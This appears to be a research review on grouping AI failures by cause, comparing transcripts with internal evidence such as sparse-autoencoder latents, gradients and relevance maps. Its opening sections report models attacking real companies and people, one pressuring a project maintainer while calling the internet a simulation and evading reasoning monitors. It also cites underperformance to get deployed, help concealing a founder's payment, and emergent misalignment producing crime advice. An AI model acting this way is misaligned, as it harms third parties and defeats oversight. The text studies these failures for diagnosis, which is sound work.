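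| Model | What it did | What it appeared to believe | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and used credentials leaked by a system that installed it | The environment was a simulation | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | It was on a replica of the internet | It stopped in the original run on realising its error, but kept attacking in most reruns |
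| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The company was real and part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it go ahead much less often |

Whether these attacks have the same cause depends on what the developer can change. Cutting off internet access would have prevented all of them. But if the developer can only change the prompt, a clear statement about authorisation would probably help with Claude Opus 4.7, while some extra evidence that the target is real would do little for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour in its training and did not identify a single root cause, so the attacks could still share one.

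In July 2026, Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have inferred what the models believed from their statements alone. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of individual actions without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing.

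AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. The technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and pressured the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

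An investigator could help settle this by rerunning the scenario and telling the model that the target is a real, unrelated person. If the attack rate stays the same, either the model doesn't believe the statement or it has a reason to attack other than thinking nobody real is involved.

### What clustering would do with these cases

Clustering by actions would probably merge many of these failures, though this is an inference from the transcripts, since none of the investigators ran a clustering. A model that thinks the user wants a low score and a model that wants to be deployed both give wrong answers to easy sums. If the reasoning is missing and the answers have the same distribution, no method of comparing the records can separate the two.

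Including the visible reasoning would help in some cases. Kimi K2 Thinking mentioned the amount of work, R1 quoted the line about deployment, and Opus 4.7 called its target real while Mythos 5 called it simulated. A stated reason can be useful for clustering even if it is false, as long as it differs when the cause differs. Mythos 5's claim would distinguish its transcripts from Opus 4.7's even if the claim didn't influence the attack.

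Treating the model's claim as the cause can lead to the wrong fix. A developer with a cluster called "thought it was a simulation" would naturally make it clearer which systems are real, but the reruns suggest that this would do little to change Mythos 5's behaviour. The same cluster could also contain transcripts from a model that was honestly mistaken, and the change would work for that model.

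Automated readers may make this error too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A language model that summarises transcripts for clustering could make the same mistake, which would then affect the embedding of its summary.

Clustering on text that includes reasoning can also separate failures that belong together. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the founder of a failing company asks GPT-5.5 to send investors a figure that leaves out $35,000 paid to him. In one run, the model sent the notice and later helped to hide the payment. In another, it sent the notice but then found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors against the founder's instructions. In a third, it refused to send the notice. The model noticed different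 things in each run and wrote very different transcripts. Clustering could easily put the first two runs in separate groups, although a rule against sending unapproved figures might have prevented both notices.

### Two models that take the same action

Researchers in model forensics have proposed a test in which the causes are known. They would create two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake. An investigator would write a report on each, and an independent judge, such as another language model, would decide whether the reports incriminate only the model that acted knowingly.

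Researchers have tried a rough version with an agent that has to repay a friend. In one condition, the prompt also gives the agent a hidden task: to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the agent repays the friend as usual, and the researchers then replace the friend's address with the lookalike everywhere in the record, so both records show a payment to the lookalike address.

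The replacement makes the test too easy. In the second record, the agent saw only the lookalike address, whereas the first record also contains the correct one. An investigator could tell the two apart by comparing addresses, without learning why an agent acts. Training two models to behave differently and giving them identical files would avoid this.

An evaluator could use such a pair of models to score a clustering method. If 100 transcripts from each model were sorted into two clusters, a purity near 50% would mean that the clusters contain almost no information about the cause. Repeating the clustering with the reasoning removed would show how much of any separation came from the models' own explanations. The evaluator could then train the model that knowingly misbehaves to write innocent explanations, and measure how far the purity falls.

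## Grouping failures by what happens inside the model

The model's internal processing might reveal differences between causes that leave the same transcript. Researchers have grouped behaviour by the parts of the input that drove each decision, by the changes that training on an example would make to the model, and by the active components of a sparse autoencoder. These methods need access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. They also rely on similarity, so they must still meet the distance condition that a change of cause alters the internal record more than a change of task does.

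### Maps of what drove a decision

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier did almost as well on horses as a deep neural network, with an average precision of 80% against 82%. But about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small source tag near the bottom, and the classifier often relied on the tag instead of the horse.

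To see what drove each decision, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels. Starting from the output, it passes the relevance $R_j$ of each unit back to the units that feed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$, so a unit that contributes twice as much receives twice the relevance. The pixels' relevance values add up to the original score, and plotting them gives a heatmap.

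Each heatmap explains only one decision. Spectral relevance analysis groups them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 squares.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, which turns the collection into a network.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. Every completely separate part of the network adds one eigenvalue of zero, so a few values near zero followed by a jump suggest how many clusters there are.
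5. Use the matching eigenvectors as new coordinates, cluster the heatmaps there, and have a person inspect the clusters.

The horse images formed four clusters. The classifier responded to a horse and rider in one cluster, to hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and to the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and the other of wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scenery and colour and didn't reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels.

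Lapuschkin and colleagues then changed some images to test the explanation. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. The analysis also exposed a fault in the neural network that people had missed when reading its heatmaps one by one. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain strips added to make the images square, and its aeroplane score fell with every other padding or cropping method the researchers tried.

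The tag still accounted for two clusters, presumably because it falls on different squares of the grid in upright and wide photographs. Removing the tags from the training images would fix both, so if failures with the same fix have the same cause, the method split a single cause across two clusters.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method on nine image datasets where they already knew the misleading feature. In eight of them, they had made the feature, such as the opacity of a watermark, match the right answer so often that each group of exceptions contained only 8 of the 800 training images. They then tried to use the clusters to identify which images had the feature. They got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both in which the misleading feature was a person's gender.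 For some of the others, acceptable clusters appeared only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't know the feature in advance could have found them. A developer looking for unknown causes wouldn't know the feature either. The number of clusters can also be hard to choose, because the jump in the eigenvalues disappears when clusters overlap. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which scaled the method up, calls this number a critical decision.

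Wrong groups can also make a repair harmful. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, one correction method raised accuracy, averaged over the groups, from 72.5% to 79.8% when Delzer and Bender gave it the true labels. With labels from the clusters, the same method lowered accuracy to 68.8%. (These figures are noisy. On one synthetic dataset, the method did better with the cluster labels than with the true ones.)

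Heatmaps are hard to use on agents. Photographs shrunk to the same size can be compared point by point, but the 500th word of one transcript doesn't correspond to any particular word in another. To compare failures on different tasks, a developer needs a record whose parts mean the same thing in every run.

### Clustering by gradients

A model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for every input. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used them to group a language model's predictions. Write $L_i(\theta)$ for the model's loss on prediction $i$, which is high when the model with parameters $\theta$ gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta L_i$ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The method compares two predictions by the cosine similarity of their gradients:

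$$s_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

This similarity has a useful meaning. A small training step on prediction $i$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The loss on prediction $j$ then becomes, to a first approximation,

$$L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx L_j(\theta) - \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

Training on one prediction also improves another if their gradients point in similar directions, but has almost no effect on it if the gradients are at right angles. So clustering by gradient comes close to grouping failures that the same further training would fix. Michaud and colleagues chose gradients for a related reason. If the model uses the same internal module for two predictions, their gradients should be similar for the parameters in that module and close to zero for irrelevant ones.

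They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that a language model with only 19 million non-embedding parameters had predicted confidently and correctly. They computed the cosine similarity for every pair of tokens, converted it to an angular similarity between 0 and 1 with the formula $1 - \arccos(s_{ij})/\pi$, and grouped the tokens into 400 clusters using spectral clustering, the technique that produced the horse clusters.

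Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The correct next number varied between texts, so comparing outputs could easily have missed what these predictions shared. In most clusters, however, the predictions were all of the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these clusters by hand and found that the model usually predicted the token for the same reason. They had no independent labels to score the clusters against.

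The method also puts each prediction in one cluster, which assumes that the model uses only one mechanism for it. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their data are evidence against it. They looked at how the loss on individual tokens fell as models grew. If a token depended on one skill, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that skill. The loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute.

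Using gradients on failures raises two more problems. First, each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so even this tiny experiment involved 190 billion numbers. Second, computing the loss requires a right answer. An exam question has one, but an agent could have completed a failed task in many ways, and the gradient depends on which way the developer chooses as the correction.

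### Sparse autoencoders and emergent misalignment

A sparse autoencoder provides a shorter record that also keeps its meaning from run to run. It rewrites the model's activity at one layer, a list of numbers $a$, as a sum:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i$$

Each latent $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i$ that varies from token to token, and $b$ is a constant. Training pushes almost all the strengths to zero, so only a few latents are active at once. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most.

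Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used latents to investigate emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training leads to broad misbehaviour, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues had discovered that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about cars for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

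These answers share hardly any text with the car advice. Software that compared transcripts would almost certainly put them in different clusters, even though the same training had produced both. To find out what connects them, Wang and colleagues compared each model before and after the bad training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour, and measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million latents had increased.
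2. They picked the 1,000 latents with some of the largest increases.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activity on every token, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment.
4. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models to see whether the misbehaviour declined, and it did.

The strongest of the ten responds to speech by morally dubious characters in the text GPT-4o learned from, and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. They suggest that the model had already learned to imitate many characters, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who would also do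 other bad things.

Outputs that look unrelated can therefore share an internal factor, and grouping by text similarity would separate them. But the toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did lead to factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and had more activity in a latent for sarcasm in fiction. The subtly wrong advice tended to activate a latent for understatement instead. No single latent produced a pattern of misbehaviour that matched any model's.

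Sorting these models by whether the toxic persona latent was active would put them all in one group, even though they misbehave in different ways. A table with a column for each latent would represent them better than assigning each model to a single group. A latent can also be active without producing misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. That increase is useful as an early warning.

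Wang and colleagues also took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice. Afterwards, only 0.5% of its answers to the test prompts were still misaligned, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. If failures are grouped by whether they share a fix, the misaligned answers belong together, but the insecure code only partly belongs with them.

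### From two models to two completions

A developer can compare versions of a model only if they have one from before the problem. Even then, the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the failure. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), also at OpenAI, describe a method that needs only the misbehaving model. It estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular completion (the text the model wrote after a prompt).

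Suppose the latent's contribution had been ordinary. Let $a_t$ be the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt and $\bar a$ its average over many prompts. The amount of activity along latent $i$ is $u_{i,t} = a_t \cdot d_i$, and the average amount is $\bar u_i = \bar a \cdot d_i$. The loss $L$ on the completion depends on this amount, and the method asks how the loss would change if the average replaced it:

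$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} = L(\bar u_i) - L(u_{i,t})$$

The loss is high when the model assigns the completion a low probability, so a positive change means the latent had been making the completion more likely.

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing approximate it with a slope. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activity at token $t$, which one calculation gives for all latents at once. The slope along latent $i$ is $g_t \cdot d_i$, and the replacement moves the activity by $(\bar a - a_t) \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the two gives the attribution:

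$$(\Delta L)_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr) = \delta_{i,t}$$

As an invented example, suppose the activity along a latent is 3, the average is 1, and the slope is −0.2. The attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If $L$ is the loss for the whole completion, replacing the latent's activity at that token with the average would divide the completion's probability by about 1.5, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. A latent generally scores highly only if it is unusually active and makes this completion more likely.

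The approximation assumes that the slope stays about the same from 3 to 1, and it can fail badly when an effect has levelled off. A latent might be so active that lowering it slightly would make no difference. Its slope would then be near zero and its attribution low, even though removing it might prevent the completion.

Many latents make a completion more likely for uninteresting reasons, such as the language of the prompt or its subject. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample both a bad completion $C$ and a good completion $C'$ from the same prompt, and subtract:

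$$\Delta\delta_{i,t} = \delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C')$$

They average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs, then rank the latents. Whatever supports both completions equally cancels out. Each comparison stays within one prompt, so differences between tasks cause much less trouble for clustering.

The subtraction has a less obvious consequence. A language model like this processes text from left to right, so its activity on the prompt is identical whichever completion follows. Only the gradients differ:

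$$\Delta\delta_{i,t} = -\bigl((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

The latent was therefore equally active before the good and bad completions. It raised the probability of the bad completion relative to the good one, but random sampling determined which one the model wrote.

### One latent behind two behaviours

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models that misbehaved in different ways. The first had learned to give false health information and had become broadly misaligned as a result. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable completions from it. The second sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it.

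In both cases they steered with each of the 100 top-ranked latents, adding it to a well-behaved model or subtracting it from the misbehaving one, and GPT-5 graded the results. Compared with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models, more of these latents changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

The same latent ranked first for both behaviours. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%. The first figure must be in percentage points, since the model had no misalignment to start with. No other latent in either set of 100 had a larger effect on either behaviour. This latent responds most to heated political argument, and the words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent because adding it made the model's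 completions aggressive and extreme.

They find the overlap surprising, and a developer reading transcripts probably would too, because agreeing with a user's mistaken belief looks too friendly, while broad misalignment looks malicious. Grouping failures by their summaries, or by embeddings of those summaries, would very likely separate the two.

Whether the two behaviours have the same cause again depends on what "cause" means. The result is evidence about a shared internal mechanism. It provides little evidence about a shared origin in training, because false health information accounts for the first behaviour and no such origin is known for the second. It also doesn't show that one practical fix would stop both. A developer could test that by retraining each model to correct one behaviour, checking that it had improved, and measuring whether the other also became less common.

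### What steering leaves open

The increases of 53% and 40% show that the latent can produce these behaviours, but they don't show that it caused any particular instance. Steering may also use strengths that never occur naturally. For each latent, Wang and colleagues chose the highest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Reducing a latent in the misbehaving model addresses the question more directly, especially if the developer only lowers it to its average. Suppose a prompt leads to undue validation in 20% of completions, but in only 15% when the provocative latent is held at its average. If the latent never prevents the behaviour, it accounts for a quarter of the bad completions, but the developer can't tell which ones. Putting them all in a "provocative" group would misclassify most of them, even though the latent does contribute to failures on that prompt.

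The published ranking also uses averages, so a latent could come first across 35 pairs because it matters greatly in ten and not at all in the other 25. Dupre la Tour and Mossing weren't trying to group failures, so they had no need to check for this. A developer who wanted groups could keep the attributions for each pair as a list of numbers and cluster the lists. They could then hold each cluster's leading latent at its average and see whether the failures in that cluster become rarer than those in the others.

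The bigger danger is grouping failures that have different causes. A latent for provocative writing is very general, and almost any behaviour that graders dislike might become more common if a model became aggressive enough. Subtracting the good completion removes factors that support the good and bad answers equally, but it wouldn't remove a dramatic tone that accompanies many kinds of bad answer without causing them.

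The formula may favour general latents too. It measures all the activity along a latent's direction, including activity from other latents that point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues found that their misalignment latents were more similar to each other than random latents were. A latent in the middle of such a group could be credited with its neighbours' activity and rank first for several behaviours, even though each depends mainly on a different neighbour.

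One easy control would be to rank latents for a dozen unrelated behaviours, including harmless ones such as telling a dramatic story. The case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger if the provocative latent ranked first only for misalignment and undue validation. Its appearance in two case studies would mean little if it also ranked first for most of the unrelated behaviours.

### Sorting individual failures by latent

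Some studies from 2026 do use latents to gather or classify individual failures, mostly in robots. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it 500 times on ten household tasks, and it failed in 48% of the runs. For each of 2,048 latents, they averaged the activity over a moving window of 40 steps, took the highest average in each run, and collected the 30 runs where it was highest.

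Of the 30 runs for latent 480, 29 were failures, and they came from four tasks. In the strongest examples, the robot had come almost to a stop near the object it was supposed to move. Grouping by task would have separated these failures.

The group may still have several causes. A robot can stall because it never grasped a pot or because it can't carry the pot it is touching, and descriptions of latent 480 on two tasks suggest both. The latent might also just respond to moka pots. The robot succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put two of them on a stove, so such a latent would be active in many failed runs without causing them. Failed runs always continued to the 520-step limit while successful ones ended early, which gave the latent more chances to reach a high value in failed runs. Rogers and colleagues present the patterns as candidate explanations and didn't steer the robot to test them.

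Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did use steering in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. In their example, a gripper closes short of a bowl, and an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If the latent for closing the gripper is active but the latent for being near the bowl is not, their system reports an early decision to close.

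The system detects failures very well but is much worse at identifying their type. On one of the robot models, $\pi_{0.5}$, its score ranked a failed run above a successful one 99% of the time. But when a language model diagnosed OpenVLA failures from the record of active latents, it named the right type in only 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well, so better writing wouldn't have helped. An internal record can therefore show clearly that a run failed but contain little information about what went wrong. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to the limited set of task stages that their latents cover.

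Their steering results also show why a latent's label needs testing. In OpenVLA, forcing a latent to stay active moved the arm in the direction the latent was named for in 12 of 14 movements. In $\pi_{0.5}$, forcing the latent named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The latent was reliably active when the robot was about to move that way, but it pushed the robot the other way, so anyone who grouped failures under its label would have been wrong about its effect.

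The grouping can also depend on the autoencoder. When Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starting points, 81% to 83% of the named latents were the same. A group based on one of the remaining latents might not reappear if someone repeated the training.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a network to sort image classifiers' predictions into four classes based on their latents: correct predictions, ordinary errors, errors on corrupted images, and errors on images that an attacker had altered. The network chose the right class for 88% of images from the easiest of three collections and 73% from the hardest. A competing method that works from the images themselves reached 86% on the easiest collection. The network learned from labelled examples, so these results don't show that clustering would find the same groups.

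The labels are also flawed, because Ma and colleagues corrupted or attacked images and attributed every resulting mistake to the corruption or attack, without first excluding images the classifier already got wrong. Some of the "corruption" errors would therefore have happened on the clean image. Ma and colleagues could have avoided this by starting only from correctly classified images, as Attaoui and colleagues did when they added masks and blur.

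## Whether internal evidence identifies causes better than transcripts

Looking inside a model takes more work and access than reading its transcripts, so developers need to know whether it reveals causes that a careful reader would miss. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

Their software, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model and works out what triggers it:

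1. The model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate judge, also Opus 4.6, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

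One of the behaviours was a coding mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B. The function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. Renaming just one of them also prevented most of the mistakes, while the rest of the program made no difference.

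Model forensics collects this kind of evidence by hand, and CHIVE produced 1,408 such investigations for Gemma alone. Karvonen and colleagues turned them into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was 15 or less, and excluded those in between. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each is an explanation the agent had chosen to test.

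Another model then read a transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call one of three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity up to five times. The first was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about that activity. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which described the activity at a chosen token in words. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which listed the most active latents at each chosen token with their labels.

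### No tool beat the transcript

The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, which is the probability that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one:

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
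| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the three predictors, and two clearly hurt Gemini. For Opus 4.8, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and the number of tokens per call. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second model, for a model that reasons before answering, and for the full set of claims before quality filtering. Having Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight didn't help either.

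Reading the transcript didn't work especially well. Even when told which cause to consider, Opus 4.8, a strong model, correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, where guessing would get 50%. The task is harder in methods that cluster written explanations, such as ProbeAgent, because the reader must also come up with the cause.

The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which were already in the transcript, but almost never the link between them. Of 479 true claims, only 3 had natural-language autoencoder output that included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUC by only 0.001.

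Some of the descriptions were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude that the default didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

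The tool helped in another case, where Gemma kept recommending that a chatbot use a model that can't generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't distinguish models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what chatbots do would make no difference.

### What CHIVE doesn't test

Most of the behaviours are simple, and anyone who can run the model can make the edit and check the result. In their blog summary, Karvonen and colleagues describe the task as a proxy for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. They still conclude that people should treat causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". In the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers is more hopeful about cases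 that are hard to test from outside. For example, a model might refrain from harm because it silently suspects a test, and it can be very hard to build a scenario realistic enough to remove that suspicion.

A bigger limitation for grouping failures is that every suspected cause in the test is a feature of the prompt, so someone reading the transcript can always see it. The test doesn't include different causes that produce the same transcript, where internal evidence could help most. It also excludes tools that change the model's activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment. Latent attribution, which estimates the effect of such a change, wasn't tested.

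Supporters often say these tools are mainly useful for suggesting causes nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had done this. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers described the four behaviours to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which predate the publication, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every combination of model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

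### A steadier marker than any latent

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for latents that distinguish failures from successes in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A program chose the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. GPT-2 got 61 of 300 prompts wrong, including 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys".

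The latent that best separated failures from successes had a label about cryptographic keys and was almost inactive on the other prompts, which suggests that GPT-2 was confusing door keys with encryption keys. But removing the latent's contribution didn't correct the mistakes, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. When the analysis was repeated with five random seeds, each producing a different set of prompts, the failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but this latent ranked first in only one of the five runs.

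The word therefore marked failure more consistently than any single latent did. It is probably also a cause, because the program chose the objects at random.

The best latents could have changed even if the internal activity was stable. The top ten separated failures from successes about equally well, so small differences between prompts could reorder them, and several probably respond to the same word. The researchers averaged the activity over the last three tokens of each prompt, which include "keys" if the prompt ends with "gave the keys to". Clustering the whole record would probably have grouped these prompts together every time, but searching the prompts for that word would have done the same.

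Knowing the word doesn't show what to fix, either. The scoring accepts only the right name as the first word, so it would count "John gave the keys to his wife" as a failure. If GPT-2 often wrote sensible phrases like that, the scoring needs to change rather than the model.

### Latents that can replace one another

Removing a latent may also have little effect because other latents carry the same information. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested latents that respond to a single word. At every layer of seven combinations of model and autoencoder, they removed each of these latents and measured how much the model's score for its word fell. The fall was significantly larger than for comparison latents in 178 of the 208 layers, so these latents usually do affect the score.

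How much they matter can depend on who trained the autoencoder. The researchers also checked whether the word kept roughly its old rank among the layer's candidates after the removal. On Gemma-3-1B, it did for 91% of latents from one family of autoencoders and 68% from another. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures for the same two families were 71% and 68%. A third family reached 96% to 98%, but only on different models, so that difference could be due to the models.

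Suppose a developer groups failures by a latent, then removes that latent to see whether the failures stop. The result might depend on which autoencoder the developer uses, because with some autoencoders other latents could take over and the failures would continue. The developer could then reject a correct explanation. Removing several related latents together would be a better test.

### Specially trained models may make tools look better

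The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden behaviour into a model and asked an agent to find it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests one reason. It examined 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after this training, using only the first five tokens of unrelated web texts.

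Even there, the average difference reflected the training. Adding this difference to the model's activity made the model write about the subject it had been trained on. An agent with this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the trace.

The emergent-misalignment models in which OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent had also been through narrow training, so the origin of an ordinary failure may not stand out as clearly. The same problem affects experiments that train copies of a model to fail for different reasons and then cluster their internal activity. The clustering might succeed only because it detects the subject of each copy's training. Mixing unrelated text into that training would make the test fairer.

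### Where internal evidence did help

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) had more success by training Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer. The observer shares the model's weights and processes the same transcript. On held-out tests of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and false claims of having run code, the observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

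Access to the model's processing seems to explain part of this advantage, because two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the observer and the transcript reader did about equally well when both could reason before answering. In a similar comparison with two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data.

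Some of the tests come close to measuring whether the observer can identify causes. In the sycophancy test, it had to determine whether the user's stated opinion had changed the model's answer, and its advantage over the other methods was among the largest on this test. However, each test has one suspected cause, whereas a developer with many failures may not suspect any cause yet.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to distinguish types of failure on hard maths problems. They restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt and counted how often it then reached the right answer. Some attempts were almost hopeless from the start, others became hopeless at a particular step, and the rest could still have succeeded at every point tested. These types call for different responses, since trying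 again helps only if the model can solve the problem.

A classifier that used internal activity separated the first two types better than the best method without it, but only by 0.055 in AUC for the larger of two models and 0.049 for the smaller. It also learned from labelled examples, which clustering doesn't have. Two other classifiers used the same internal activity from the larger model but had different training. In 76% of comparisons, one of them gave a higher score to an attempt that became hopeless partway than to one that could still have succeeded. The other did so in 40%. The same activity can therefore support opposite orderings, depending on the classifier's training.

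### Predicting a cause and grouping by cause

None of these studies of language models compares two clusterings of the same failures, and a method could be good at explaining failures but bad at clustering them, or the reverse. Suppose two causes produce different patterns of activity, but no tool can describe the difference in words. The tools would do badly on CHIVE's test, although clustering the patterns could separate the causes perfectly. In another case, a tool might answer questions about a suspected cause correctly while most of the model's activity reflects the subject of the task. Clustering all of that activity would then group the failures by subject.

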